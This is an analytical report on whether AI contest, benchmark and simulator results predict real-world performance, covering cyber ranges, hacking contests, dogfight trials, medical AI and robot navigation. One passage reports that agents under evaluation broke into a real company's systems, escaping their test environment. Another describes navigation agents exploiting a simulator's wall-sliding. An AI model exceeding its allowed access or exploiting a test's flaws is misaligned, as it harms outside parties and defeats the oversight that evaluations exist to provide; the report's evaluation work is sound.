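| Project Vend, first phase, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Became profitable |
| Andon Market, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at opening | $100,000 fell to $60,000 by September |
| Stockholm café, 2026 | Gemini | Under ten purchases on most days by November |
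| Competitive Vending-Bench, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 on average |

The table can't show how much simulated and real performance differ, because both the model and the business change from row to row. The closest to a matched pair is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran the Project Vend shop during the shop's profitable period. Andon Labs also tested it on Vending-Bench 2, where it was among the best models in late 2025. Both results were favorable, but in the office the model had a checklist, a second agent as its boss, and people who carried the boxes.

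Researchers have since built many more simulated businesses, including a supermarket, a cross-border online shop and groups of stores that share a warehouse, as *AutoVend* (2026) describes. Real agent-run shops with published accounts are still rare. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the software behind its own shops, so that other people could hand businesses to agents. If those users publish their accounts, it will be easier to compare the same model's results in simulated and real shops.

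### A machine among human hackers

Hacking contests have an advantage over simulated shops because they can use real software. The first large contest for machines, DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, did not. Seven automatic systems played a form of capture the flag. Each had its own copies of a set of programs, and earned points by keeping them secure and working and by exploiting flaws in the other systems' copies. The systems had to find flaws in programs they had never seen, without source code or human help.

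The programs ran on a stripped-down operating system that DARPA had made for the contest. It had seven system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system), whereas Linux has hundreds. This removed much of the complexity that real attackers and defenders face.

Mayhem, a system from the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. Later that week, it competed against 14 leading human teams in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The organisers used DARPA's simplified system there too, so that a machine could take part. Mayhem finished last, not far behind the team above it.

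Mayhem came first of seven, then last of 15 when it played much the same game against much stronger opponents. Because little else changed, the two results are an unusually clean test of how much the choice of opponent matters. Last place was still respectable, because the human teams were among the best in the world. But they were playing on a platform that suited Mayhem, so the result probably overstates how well it would have done against them on ordinary software.

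### Planted flaws and real ones

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, moved to real open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in widely used programs, and seven finalists built systems that combined language models with older methods of program analysis to find and repair the flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86%, at the final in August 2025 and repaired 43. Team Atlanta, led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, won the $4 million first prize.

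The 86% combines the results of all seven systems. A flaw counted as found if any one of them found it, so a company that installed only the winner's system should expect a lower rate.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced repairs for 11 of them. These finds are direct evidence that the ability carries over to live software, since the flaws were in programs that people were already using. But the success rate on such flaws can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many the systems missed. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that have survived years of use and review.

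A repair that passes the contest's checks may still not satisfy the people who maintain the program, as with many of the SWE-Bench repairs.

The finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, and the organisers offered another $1.4 million to teams that put them to use in critical software. But by 2026, companies were also using general-purpose language models to check their own code on a large scale, and the fullest public evidence from live software concerns one of these models.

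### Networks without defenders

A planted flaw tests one step of an attack, but an intruder in a company's network usually has to complete many. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore built two cyber ranges, simulated networks of several computers with weaknesses arranged in a sequence. An agent starts inside the network with an objective and has to work out and carry out the whole attack by itself. AISI counts the steps it completes. The Last Ones imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, while Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system.

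AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and 22 steps on average. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later and stronger version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, when every other model had failed all ten. With only ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, by the exact method used earlier for contest scores.

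The ranges have no security staff to look into alerts and shut intruders out, as real companies do. AISI installed security software in its ranges but did not set it to block anything. Passages from its paper, quoted in dgavey's Hacker News discussion *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, show that it recorded the alerts agents triggered but did not take points off for them. The ranges also have fewer computers, services and files than most real networks, so an agent has less irrelevant material to search through.

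A small chance of detection at each step can greatly reduce the chance that a long attack succeeds. Suppose that an agent could always finish the 32 steps if nobody interfered, and that defenders end the attack as soon as they notice anything.

| Chance that defenders notice each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 52% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 3% |

Real defenders are slower than this, and an agent that knew it was being watched might behave more carefully. AISI's scores don't show how these effects balance out. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, reports that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. The ranges are a better guide to networks that nobody monitors, and many small organisations have no security staff.

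### Mythos on live software

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in two skills, finding flaws in software and exploiting them. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests. In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on each skill separately.

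Epoch AI found a real jump in exploiting software flaws. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The sceptics had good reasons for seeing little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some of the published comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older tests, so those tests couldn't show which was better. Newer, harder tests did show a difference.

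Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws that was still hard enough to be useful, so it used real-world data instead, counting the serious flaws that 21 organisations had publicly recorded. In April the count was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above.

A 262% increase means 3.6 times as many flaws. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were also searching much harder. If an older model found as many flaws per dollar, spending 3.6 times as much on it would have produced the same increase. Epoch AI cites the company AISLE, which claims that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

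The results from curl, a data-transfer program that developers have audited unusually thoroughly, also suggest a modest gain. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Other partners were more enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks reported that the newest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, though it was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

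Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too, which left the practical gain unclear. The clearest improvement may be that it raised fewer false alarms. If two tools each find ten real flaws, one in a list of 100 reports and the other in a list of 20, the second saves its users 80 checks.

Glasswing found flaws in real software, but nobody held the budget fixed, so the totals could reflect either a better model or a bigger search. A contest can give every entrant the same budget, but its task is simpler.

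### When tests understate ability

Agents tested without defenders may still be able to attack real organisations. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. One incident isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that a test environment can fail to contain the agents being tested.

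Tests can also understate a model's ability, and one common reason is a limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. When AISI raised agents' limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million in its research on the ranges, their scores rose by up to 59% and were still rising at the higher limit. But Epoch AI notes that the much older GPT-4o had stopped improving well before 10 million tokens, so a higher limit would not have helped it.

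The number of attempts matters as well. Many tests report how often a model succeeds on a single try. If the model succeeds in a share *p* of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. At a 30% success rate, which Mythos Preview had on each of AISI's ranges, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may fail for the same reason each time, and a failed attack may alert the target. Still, a model with a low success rate on single attempts can be a serious threat.

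Whether to judge an AI system by its average or its best attempt depends on the job. The best of ten attacks on a network may be a fair guide to the danger, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. But Claude's best run of the first Vending-Bench was a poor guide to how it would run a shop, because one disastrous week can wipe out the profits of ten good ones.

Some tests contain tasks that nobody could complete. In ExploitGym, models try to exploit 898 known flaws, but its developers estimated that only 60% to 70% can be exploited in the required way. Epoch AI therefore took 65% as the highest possible score. By that estimate, a model that scores 40% has completed about 62% of the possible tasks.

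Weak tools can also limit how well a model performs. The first Vending-Bench gave its agents a simple loop and a working memory of 30,000 tokens, and Claudius began with few ways to track customers or costs. The second phase of Project Vend suggests that better tools and stricter procedures can help a good deal, though the models had improved as well. But when Backlund and Petersson varied the working memory of GPT-4o mini, a small model, it did worse with more memory.

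Time limits are harder to judge, because extra time helps only an agent that can use it. Many of the early Vending-Bench agents had stopped selling long before their 2,000 messages ran out, so a longer run would mostly have added daily fees. AISI's agents, by contrast, were still making progress when their budget ran out, so their scores are a minimum for what the same models could do with more money.

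## How contest results were used in public policy and investment arguments

People who did not run a contest often use its results. A defence secretary may cite a result in a speech, a company may lead a press release with it, and a commentator may treat it as a sign that one country is ahead of another. Claims about the result tend to become stronger as people repeat them. Observers can also easily credit a contest with a decision that people had already made or made for other reasons.

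### The 5–0 score in Washington

In September 2020, about three weeks after Heron's agent beat Banger, US Defense Secretary Mark Esper brought up the result at a Pentagon conference on AI. He said the agent's "resounding victory" showed that algorithms could outperform humans "in virtual dogfights", according to the official text, *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*.

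The word "virtual" kept that claim accurate. But Esper presented the result as an example of machine learning's "tectonic impact" on the future of warfare, a much broader claim than five simulated fights with perfect information could support. Esper gave other reasons for investing in AI, including Russian and Chinese weapons programmes and the American experience with smart bombs and stealth aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. Esper added that AI's role was to support human decision-makers, not replace them.

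Esper then announced that the simulations would lead to a "real-world competition" between full-size aircraft in 2024. DARPA had intended from the start to move from simulation to real aircraft, so the 5–0 score did not prompt this plan. According to Breaking Defense's *AI To Fly In Dogfight Tests By 2024*, a DARPA spokesperson declined to call the flights a competition between humans and AI, and described them as tests of teamwork. Pilots would manage the wider battle while their aircraft flew the dogfights, and sensors would monitor the pilots' attention and stress to gauge how much they trusted the AI.

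DARPA expected the first one-on-one dogfights in the air between January and March 2023. They took place that September, about six months behind DARPA's schedule but ahead of Esper's.

Some press reports went further than Esper. The Washington Examiner's *‘We must stay ahead’* suggested that, if the victory was any indication, the United States would be at a disadvantage in battle should Chinese and Russian investment in AI outpace its own. The trials could not support a comparison between countries, because the agent, the pilot and the simulator were all American. *The Future of Air Warfare*, a commentary from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, observed that people often greet such a decisive result as the end of one era and the start of another.

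DARPA later quoted Esper to support its own case. A slide in *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021) included his words under a heading claiming that the contest "proves AI outperforms human in aspects of air combat". Esper had been describing DARPA's own contest, so quoting him added authority but no new evidence.

On the same slide, Javorsek called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance would lose to an opponent who had it. This may be true, but the trials did not test it, because they matched an AI flying alone against a pilot with no AI assistant. He had better evidence for another point on the slide, that teams without the resources of the largest technology companies had within months built an agent that could beat an expert pilot.

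The closest thing to a public result from the later flights is Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's account of flying in the AI-controlled X-62A in May 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Kendall called the AI and a pilot with more than 2,000 flight hours "roughly an even fight". He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot, according to The Cipher Brief. This is one official's impression of one flight, and Kendall was arguing for more autonomy at the time. Still, the contest he described was much closer than the earlier 5–0 result, although the software and the rules had both changed.

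Kendall and other senior officials cited rivals' programmes as one reason for the Air Force's plan to acquire more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft. In these statements, none of them credited the AlphaDogfight result with prompting the plan.

### From board games to war

The Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, published in the same month as the trials, made a broader argument. In it, the political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned that China could overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. They extrapolated to war from DeepMind's game-playing systems. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and AlphaStar followed with victories in StarCraft II. They concluded that "in any structured contest between offense and defense, AI will dominate humans", and applied this to American football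 and to "analogous military competitions" on land, at sea, in the air and in space.

The claim that the systems had defeated "all competitors" was wrong about AlphaStar, which had lost to MaNa when it had to control the game camera, and whose final version ranked below the very best players. The conclusion also depends on the word "structured", but war has no fixed set of moves and no agreed way to win, and an enemy may choose to fight elsewhere or differently.

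Allison and Schmidt had a second argument that did not depend on games. Pilots observe, orient themselves, decide and act, and whoever completes this cycle faster can outmanoeuvre the other. Because a computer can complete it many times faster than a person, they expected it to become irresponsible to send a human pilot against an AI. Speed is an advantage, as AlphaDogfight showed at the merge, but the argument also assumes that the AI observes correctly. Reacting faster does not help an agent that is responding to a false radar track.

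They also used results in international competitions as one of six headings for comparing China with the United States, alongside research papers, talent and investment. Their examples included university drone contests, an informatics olympiad for secondary school students, and a Go program from the Chinese company Tencent. Such results may provide some evidence about a country's education and research, but very little about how well its armed forces could use AI.

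Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to recommend an American strategy. A January 2021 draft of the commission's *Final Report* (2021) opened by claiming that a computer's victory at Go had "shocked other nations into action" but not the United States. The draft cited Allison and Schmidt's essay as evidence that China was already an equal in some areas of AI, so the commission was relying partly on its own chair's article.

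AlphaDogfight played a smaller part in the commission's argument than its fame might suggest. The draft's introduction and its chapter on warfare don't mention the trials, and neither does the published summary of that chapter, *AI and Warfare*. As evidence that autonomous weapons were spreading, the commission cited Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions against Armenia in 2020. It recommended that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and make its forces ready to use AI by 2025.

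The commission also warned that AI systems need rigorous testing because they may operate "differently in the real world than in a testbed". This warning makes its use of the Go result easier to defend. The commission treated the victory as a signal that other governments had responded to, not as proof that AI was ready for war.

### Heron's victory as a selling point

Shield AI, an American company that builds military drones and the software that flies them, bought Heron in July 2021. In the announcement, Shield AI (2021) described Heron as a company known for "decisively defeating" an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It named the AlphaDogfight trials but did not mention that the fights took place in a simulator.

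Shield AI's executives drew much larger conclusions from this result. Ryan Tseng, the chief executive, said that Heron had the most advanced AI pilot for fighter aircraft in the United States. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder, predicted that "militaries without AI-pilots won't stand a chance." The announcement added urgency by citing a Chinese claim to have developed an AI that could defeat China's best pilots. Ryan Tseng called the Chinese results "comparable", but the announcement does not describe the conditions of the Chinese fights, so readers could not check the comparison.

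The announcement featured the score prominently, but the score was not the only reason for the deal. Brett Darcey, Heron's general manager, said Shield AI stood out because its AI pilot had already worked in combat operations without satellite navigation or communications. Heron's contest victory could not provide that kind of evidence from the field.

In March 2026 the combined company, Shield AI, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12.7 billion, more than double its valuation a year earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Defense Startup Shield AI Nabs $2 Billion at $12.7 Billion Value* (2026) attributed this to investors' demand for defence technology and AI. In November, Shield AI announced another $2.5 billion at a valuation of $28.8 billion, and the purchase of a radar company, in *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion* (2026).

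These figures reflect investors' expectations about all of Shield AI's products and about military budgets, so they don't measure the value of a 5–0 victory alone. The company sells the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically. *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the US Air Force chose the company in February 2026 to supply software for its planned uncrewed fighters. Shield AI is also developing an uncrewed jet, the X-BAT. *Shield AI lands $150M Navy contract to advance AI-piloted fighter jet* (Cook, 2026) reports that the US Navy committed $150 million to the jet in October and that the company matched it.

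Shield AI used part of the money it raised in March to buy Aechelon Technology, which makes simulation software. In Cushman's *Shield AI raises USD2 billion, acquires Aechelon Technology*, a Shield AI spokesperson explained the purchase by saying that preparing autonomous systems for real use takes "massive computing, high-fidelity simulation, and sustained deployment". The company wanted data from deployed aircraft to improve the systems it trained in simulation. This position is more careful than the one in the 2021 announcement because it treats simulation as one part of a process that also needs results from the field.

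### AlphaGo moments

Commentators often compare a new contest victory with AlphaGo's. Bunker and Bunker (2026) called MAVLab's April 2025 victory in Abu Dhabi an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for weaponised drones around the world. Their article, *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, appeared in Small Wars Journal, which covers irregular warfare.

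The article's abstract describes the race as the first in which an autonomous drone beat three human champions on a competitive course. Swift had beaten three champions in 2022, though in races its developers arranged rather than at a public championship. The abstract also omits the January 2026 series, a month before the article appeared, in which Minchan Kim beat TII Racing's drone. A single human win does not cancel the earlier result, but readers need both to judge whether machines have overtaken the best pilots. The comparison with Go is also weak because AlphaGo's successors soon became far stronger than any professional in ordinary play, whereas the best racing drones and the best pilots were still beating each other.

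The phrase "AlphaGo moment" also implies an effect on governments. According to a popular account, AlphaGo shocked China's leaders into launching the national AI plan of July 2017, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Allison and Schmidt, relying on a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, traced the plan to President Xi Jinping's reaction when a Go champion lost to the program. A Hudson Institute article dates the turning point to AlphaGo's victory over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, less than two months before the plan.

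The order of events rules out the stronger versions of this story.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | China's cabinet names AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul |
| May 2016 | Chinese ministries issue a three-year action plan for AI |
| March 2017 | China's science minister says that a national AI plan is in preparation |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen |
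| July 2017 | China's cabinet publishes the national plan |

Officials were already writing the plan when Ke Jie lost, so his defeat cannot have started it. Lee Sedol's defeat came early enough to have influenced the plan, and could have brought it more money or attention from senior leaders. But AI was already a priority eight months before that match, and officials had other reasons to act, including the rapid progress of deep learning and the American government's reports on AI in late 2016.

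The published plan does not mention AlphaGo, but official documents often leave out what prompted them, so the matches may still have influenced it. The Hudson Institute's article also reports that Chinese censors banned live online coverage of the Ke Jie match, which suggests that officials cared how the public would see a defeat. The available evidence supports the view that AlphaGo helped raise interest in AI in China, but not that it caused the plan.

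The story that one game moved China to act became an argument in American public policy. If it was true, as the commission's draft implied, American inaction looked like complacency. The case for an American strategy could have rested on China's spending and research, without any claim about what had prompted them.

### Watson and Babylon

Two companies used their systems' success at answering questions to suggest that the systems could help treat patients. Within days of Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM announced plans to adapt the system for healthcare. Watson had shown that a computer could interpret difficult clues and find short factual answers quickly. Each clue had one accepted answer, which the show's writers knew in advance, whereas a cancer specialist has to choose between treatments when the records are incomplete and nobody knows which choice would have worked best.

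MD Anderson Cancer Center began a project with IBM in 2012 to build a tool to advise cancer doctors. In 2016 auditors from the University of Texas System reported that the centre had spent about $62 million on it. The tool had not gone into clinical use, and it did not work with the centre's new electronic records system.

The auditors examined how the centre had bought and managed the Watson project, and stated that they were not judging the system's scientific basis or what it could do. They criticised the centre for avoiding its normal purchasing procedures and for paying some bills before it had received the work. Critics often cite the audit as proof that Watson failed at medicine. It does show that a great deal can go wrong between a demonstration and a working product, but not how good the system's advice would have been.

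Better evidence about the advice comes from Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In 2018 the health news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described some of its recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. The documents also showed that IBM had trained the system largely on invented patients, at most a few hundred for each type of cancer. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had written these cases and supplied the recommended treatments.

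A system trained this way learns to match the judgments of the doctors who wrote the cases. Its training leaves out what happened to patients after treatment and covers only the complications that the doctors thought to include. In one example that STAT reported, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. That patient was also invented, and STAT found no evidence that the system had harmed a real patient.

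IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell most of its Watson Health data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Press reports put the price at more than $1 billion, while IBM had spent about $4 billion on acquisitions to build the business. Much of what IBM sold was medical data and imaging software from those acquisitions, so the loss can't be attributed to the quiz-playing technology alone.

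Babylon Health was a British company that offered video appointments and a symptom-checking chatbot. In June 2018 it announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions from the exam that doctors must pass to become general practitioners in Britain. The average pass mark over the previous five years had been 72%. Babylon presented the result as evidence that its AI could give health advice on a par with doctors'.

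The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, objected that Babylon had used revision materials that did not necessarily match the real exam. It also said an exam score could not show that an app does what a doctor does. The written questions make up only part of the qualification, which also assesses how candidates deal with patients.

Babylon had published a second comparison, in which its system and several doctors diagnosed written cases. Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong, three specialists in medical computing, reviewed it in *The Lancet* later that year. They found no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and warned that it might do significantly worse. They objected, among other things, that doctors rather than patients had entered the symptoms. Bean and colleagues later found that the chatbots they tested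 did far better with complete descriptions than with what ordinary people told them.

Babylon kept growing despite these criticisms. Matt Hancock, who became Britain's health secretary a few weeks after the exam announcement, publicly praised its service for National Health Service patients. He was enthusiastic about digital medicine in general and valued the convenience of seeing a doctor by video, so his praise is not evidence that the exam score persuaded the government. Babylon joined the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 through a merger that valued it at about $4.2 billion.

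The company collapsed in August 2023. Its American operations closed, and administrators sold the British business. By then it was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and most of its revenue came from American contracts that paid it fixed amounts to manage patients' care. The collapse did not prove the critics right, because a company with good software can also fail this way. But Fraser and colleagues had identified the weakness in the evidence three years before investors bought shares on the stock exchange.

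### From the Urban Challenge to robotaxis

DARPA's races for self-driving vehicles are the best example of contests that showed where a technology was heading but gave a poor idea of how long the work would take. In this case, the policy came before the contests. In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015, and DARPA held the races to speed up the research.

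The last race, the Urban Challenge, took place in November 2007 at a disused air force base in California. Eleven driverless vehicles had six hours to complete about 60 miles of missions while obeying traffic laws. They had to park, merge and take turns at junctions while sharing the roads with each other and several dozen human-driven cars. Six vehicles finished. Boss, from Carnegie Mellon University, won the $2 million first prize, and Stanford University's Junior came second.

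This was a much more realistic test than a simulator, because the vehicles used their own sensors on real roads. But DARPA had closed the roads to the public and gave each team a digital map of the course. The vehicles met no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. The human drivers were professionals who knew they were sharing the road with robots, and organisers could stop any vehicle by remote control. Even under these conditions, five of the eleven vehicles failed to finish, and two of the finishers collided with each other.

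The race attracted people who went on to build the self-driving car industry. Google started its own project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's racing team, and hired Chris Urmson, who had been the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's team. The project later became the company Waymo.

Forecasts soon exceeded what the technology could do. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true on time, and the military also fell far short of Congress's 2015 goal.

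Waymo opened a ride service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, nearly 13 years after the Urban Challenge. By 2026 it was selling driverless rides in several American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo kept some of the contest's restrictions and spent years removing the others. Its cars still work within service areas that the company chooses and maps, and they can ask remote staff for advice.

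An accident involving its rival Cruise shows why the remaining conditions took so long. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit the pedestrian, then tried to pull over and dragged the person about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A car should usually pull over after a collision, but the Urban Challenge could not have exposed this exception because it had no pedestrians.

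### The case for holding contests

The Urban Challenge is also the best argument for contests. It brought talented engineers together, showed which methods worked and gave Google a reason to try something harder, although it did not show that driverless cars were ready. The AlphaDogfight trials did some of the same things on a smaller scale. Heron, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin, one of the world's largest defence contractors, in what The War Zone called a major upset. A conventional purchasing process might never have compared the two. DARPA also did not need to offer a large prize. Fortune reports that Heron won only bragging rights and Javorsek's old flight helmet.

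These benefits justify a research agency funding further tests more easily than they justify a buyer purchasing a system. Suppose that one contest winner in five works in the field, and that a working system would be worth $500 million. A winner is then worth $100 million on average. A $10 million field test that shows which winners work is a good investment, but a $400 million fleet bought based on the victory alone is a bad one.

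Most of the trouble in these cases arose when people used a contest result as evidence of what a system could already do in practice, although the result could only justify further testing. Esper's speech mostly avoided this mistake, because it used a simulated victory to announce a flight test. Babylon made the mistake when it used an exam score to suggest that its service was already as good as a doctor.

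### What US regulators require of performance claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The rule covers both stated and implied claims. A company that advertises a specific level of proof, such as a laboratory test, must have at least that much. Vague praise is harder to police than a number, so Microsoft's phrase "medical superintelligence" would be harder to test than its claim that its system is four times as accurate as physicians.

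The FTC applied this rule to DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. According to the FTC's complaint, the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the service's legal advice. Under an order that the FTC finalized in February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. It may no longer claim that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

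In a second case, a company had tested its product on the wrong material. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was built to classify academic writing, but Workado marketed the tool for all kinds of text. In independent testing on general text, the tool was right only 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The gap, by the definition used for contests, is 45 percentage points. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of such tools unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim.

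The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also oversees the AI claims that companies use to attract investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to make its investment predictions more accurate, but according to the SEC it could not do this.

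These cases all ended in settlements, so no court ruled on how closely a test must match the conditions of use. They also involved claims that were false or had little support. A true statement about a contest, such as Heron's 5–0 score, is harder to challenge because a regulator would have to show that it misled people about what the system could do elsewhere. The Pentagon cannot rely on advertising law to establish what an AI pilot can do outside a contest before buying it, so it has to test the aircraft itself.

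## Measuring whether simulated results predict real ones

A buyer who has to test an AI system anyway can learn how far to trust the simulator in future by running several systems both in the simulator and on the real task, then comparing the scores. The two sets of scores don't have to match for the simulator to be useful. A simulator that overstates every robot's score by 30 points will still show which one is best, which may be all that an engineer choosing between designs needs. But it will mislead a buyer who wants to know whether the best robot is good enough.

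### Correlation and rank violations

Researchers usually report the Pearson correlation, *r*, between simulated and real scores. It measures how close the policies lie to a rising straight line on a graph of one score against the other. Let *s* be the amount by which a policy's simulated score exceeds the average simulated score, and *t* the same for its real score. Then

*r* = (sum of *s* × *t*) / √(sum of *s*² × sum of *t*²)

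A value of 1 means that the policies lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly a simulator misorders policies, which correlation does not directly show. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed using it alongside correlation. For each policy, the evaluator finds every other policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and records the largest gap in real success between it and any of them. A policy with no such errors gets zero. MMRV is the average of these gaps over all the policies, so confusing two nearly equal policies raises it only slightly.

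The table shows five invented policies in three invented simulators.

| Policy (invented example) | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 50% | 55% |
| D | 30% | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| E | 20% | 65% | 20% | 45% |
| Correlation, *r* | | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
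| Real success of simulated winner | | 80% | 60% | 80% |

In Simulator 2, the values of *s* are 21, 26, 1, −19 and −29, and the values of *t* are 32, 12, 2, −18 and −28. The products add up to 2,140, and the squares add up to 2,320 for *s* and 2,280 for *t*, so *r* is 2,140 / √(2,320 × 2,280), or 0.93. Simulator 2 puts only A and B in the wrong order, and their real success rates are 20 points apart. A and B each count for 0.20 and the other three for zero, so the MMRV is 0.40 / 5, or 0.08.

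Simulator 1 is wrong by 31 points on average, yet it orders the policies perfectly. Simulator 2 is wrong by only 5 points on average and has a high correlation, but it wrongly ranks policy B first, so a buyer who relied on it would get a robot that succeeds 60% of the time instead of 80%. Simulator 3 has a lower correlation than Simulator 2 and the same MMRV, but it ranks the right policy first because its ordering mistakes are all among the weaker policies. An evaluator should therefore also report how much real performance a buyer would lose by choosing the simulated winner.

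A correlation based on five policies is also imprecise. If the five are a random sample of the policies that might have entered, the usual approximate 95% interval around 0.93 runs from 0.27 to above 0.99.

### Sliding along the walls

In an early study of this kind, *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked whether the agents that did best in a simulator would also do best on a robot. They examined the simulator used in the 2019 AI Habitat Challenge, where contestants' agents had to find their way to a given point in a simulated building.

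Researchers scanned a laboratory room in 3D, with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, and loaded the scans into the simulator. They then trained nine agents of their own and ran each one along the same routes in the real room and the simulator. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

Under the contest's settings, nearly every agent reached its goal almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. For a score that also rewarded short routes, the correlation was 0.60. Ranking the agents by that score in simulation put 9 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order.

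Part of the problem was that a simulated agent that walked into a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. The agents had learned to use this sliding to shorten their routes. The contest's score also measured each slide as a straight line, so some routes appeared to pass through walls and were measured as shorter than the shortest possible path.

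Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with sliding off and no random error, raised the correlation between simulated and real success from 0.18 to 0.84 and cut the number of misordered pairs from nine to five. But they chose these settings because they worked best for the same nine agents in the same room, so 0.84 is probably too high, much as a winning policy's simulated score is. Testing the settings on new agents would have given a fairer estimate.

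The contest's original settings did identify the best agent, but its lead was so small that a tiny amount of noise could have changed the result. On the score that rewarded short routes, it got 0.81 in simulation, while two others got 0.80. On the robot, it got 0.74 and they got 0.61 and 0.58. With sliding turned off, its simulated lead over the runner-up grew to 0.06.

### Policies trained on real robots

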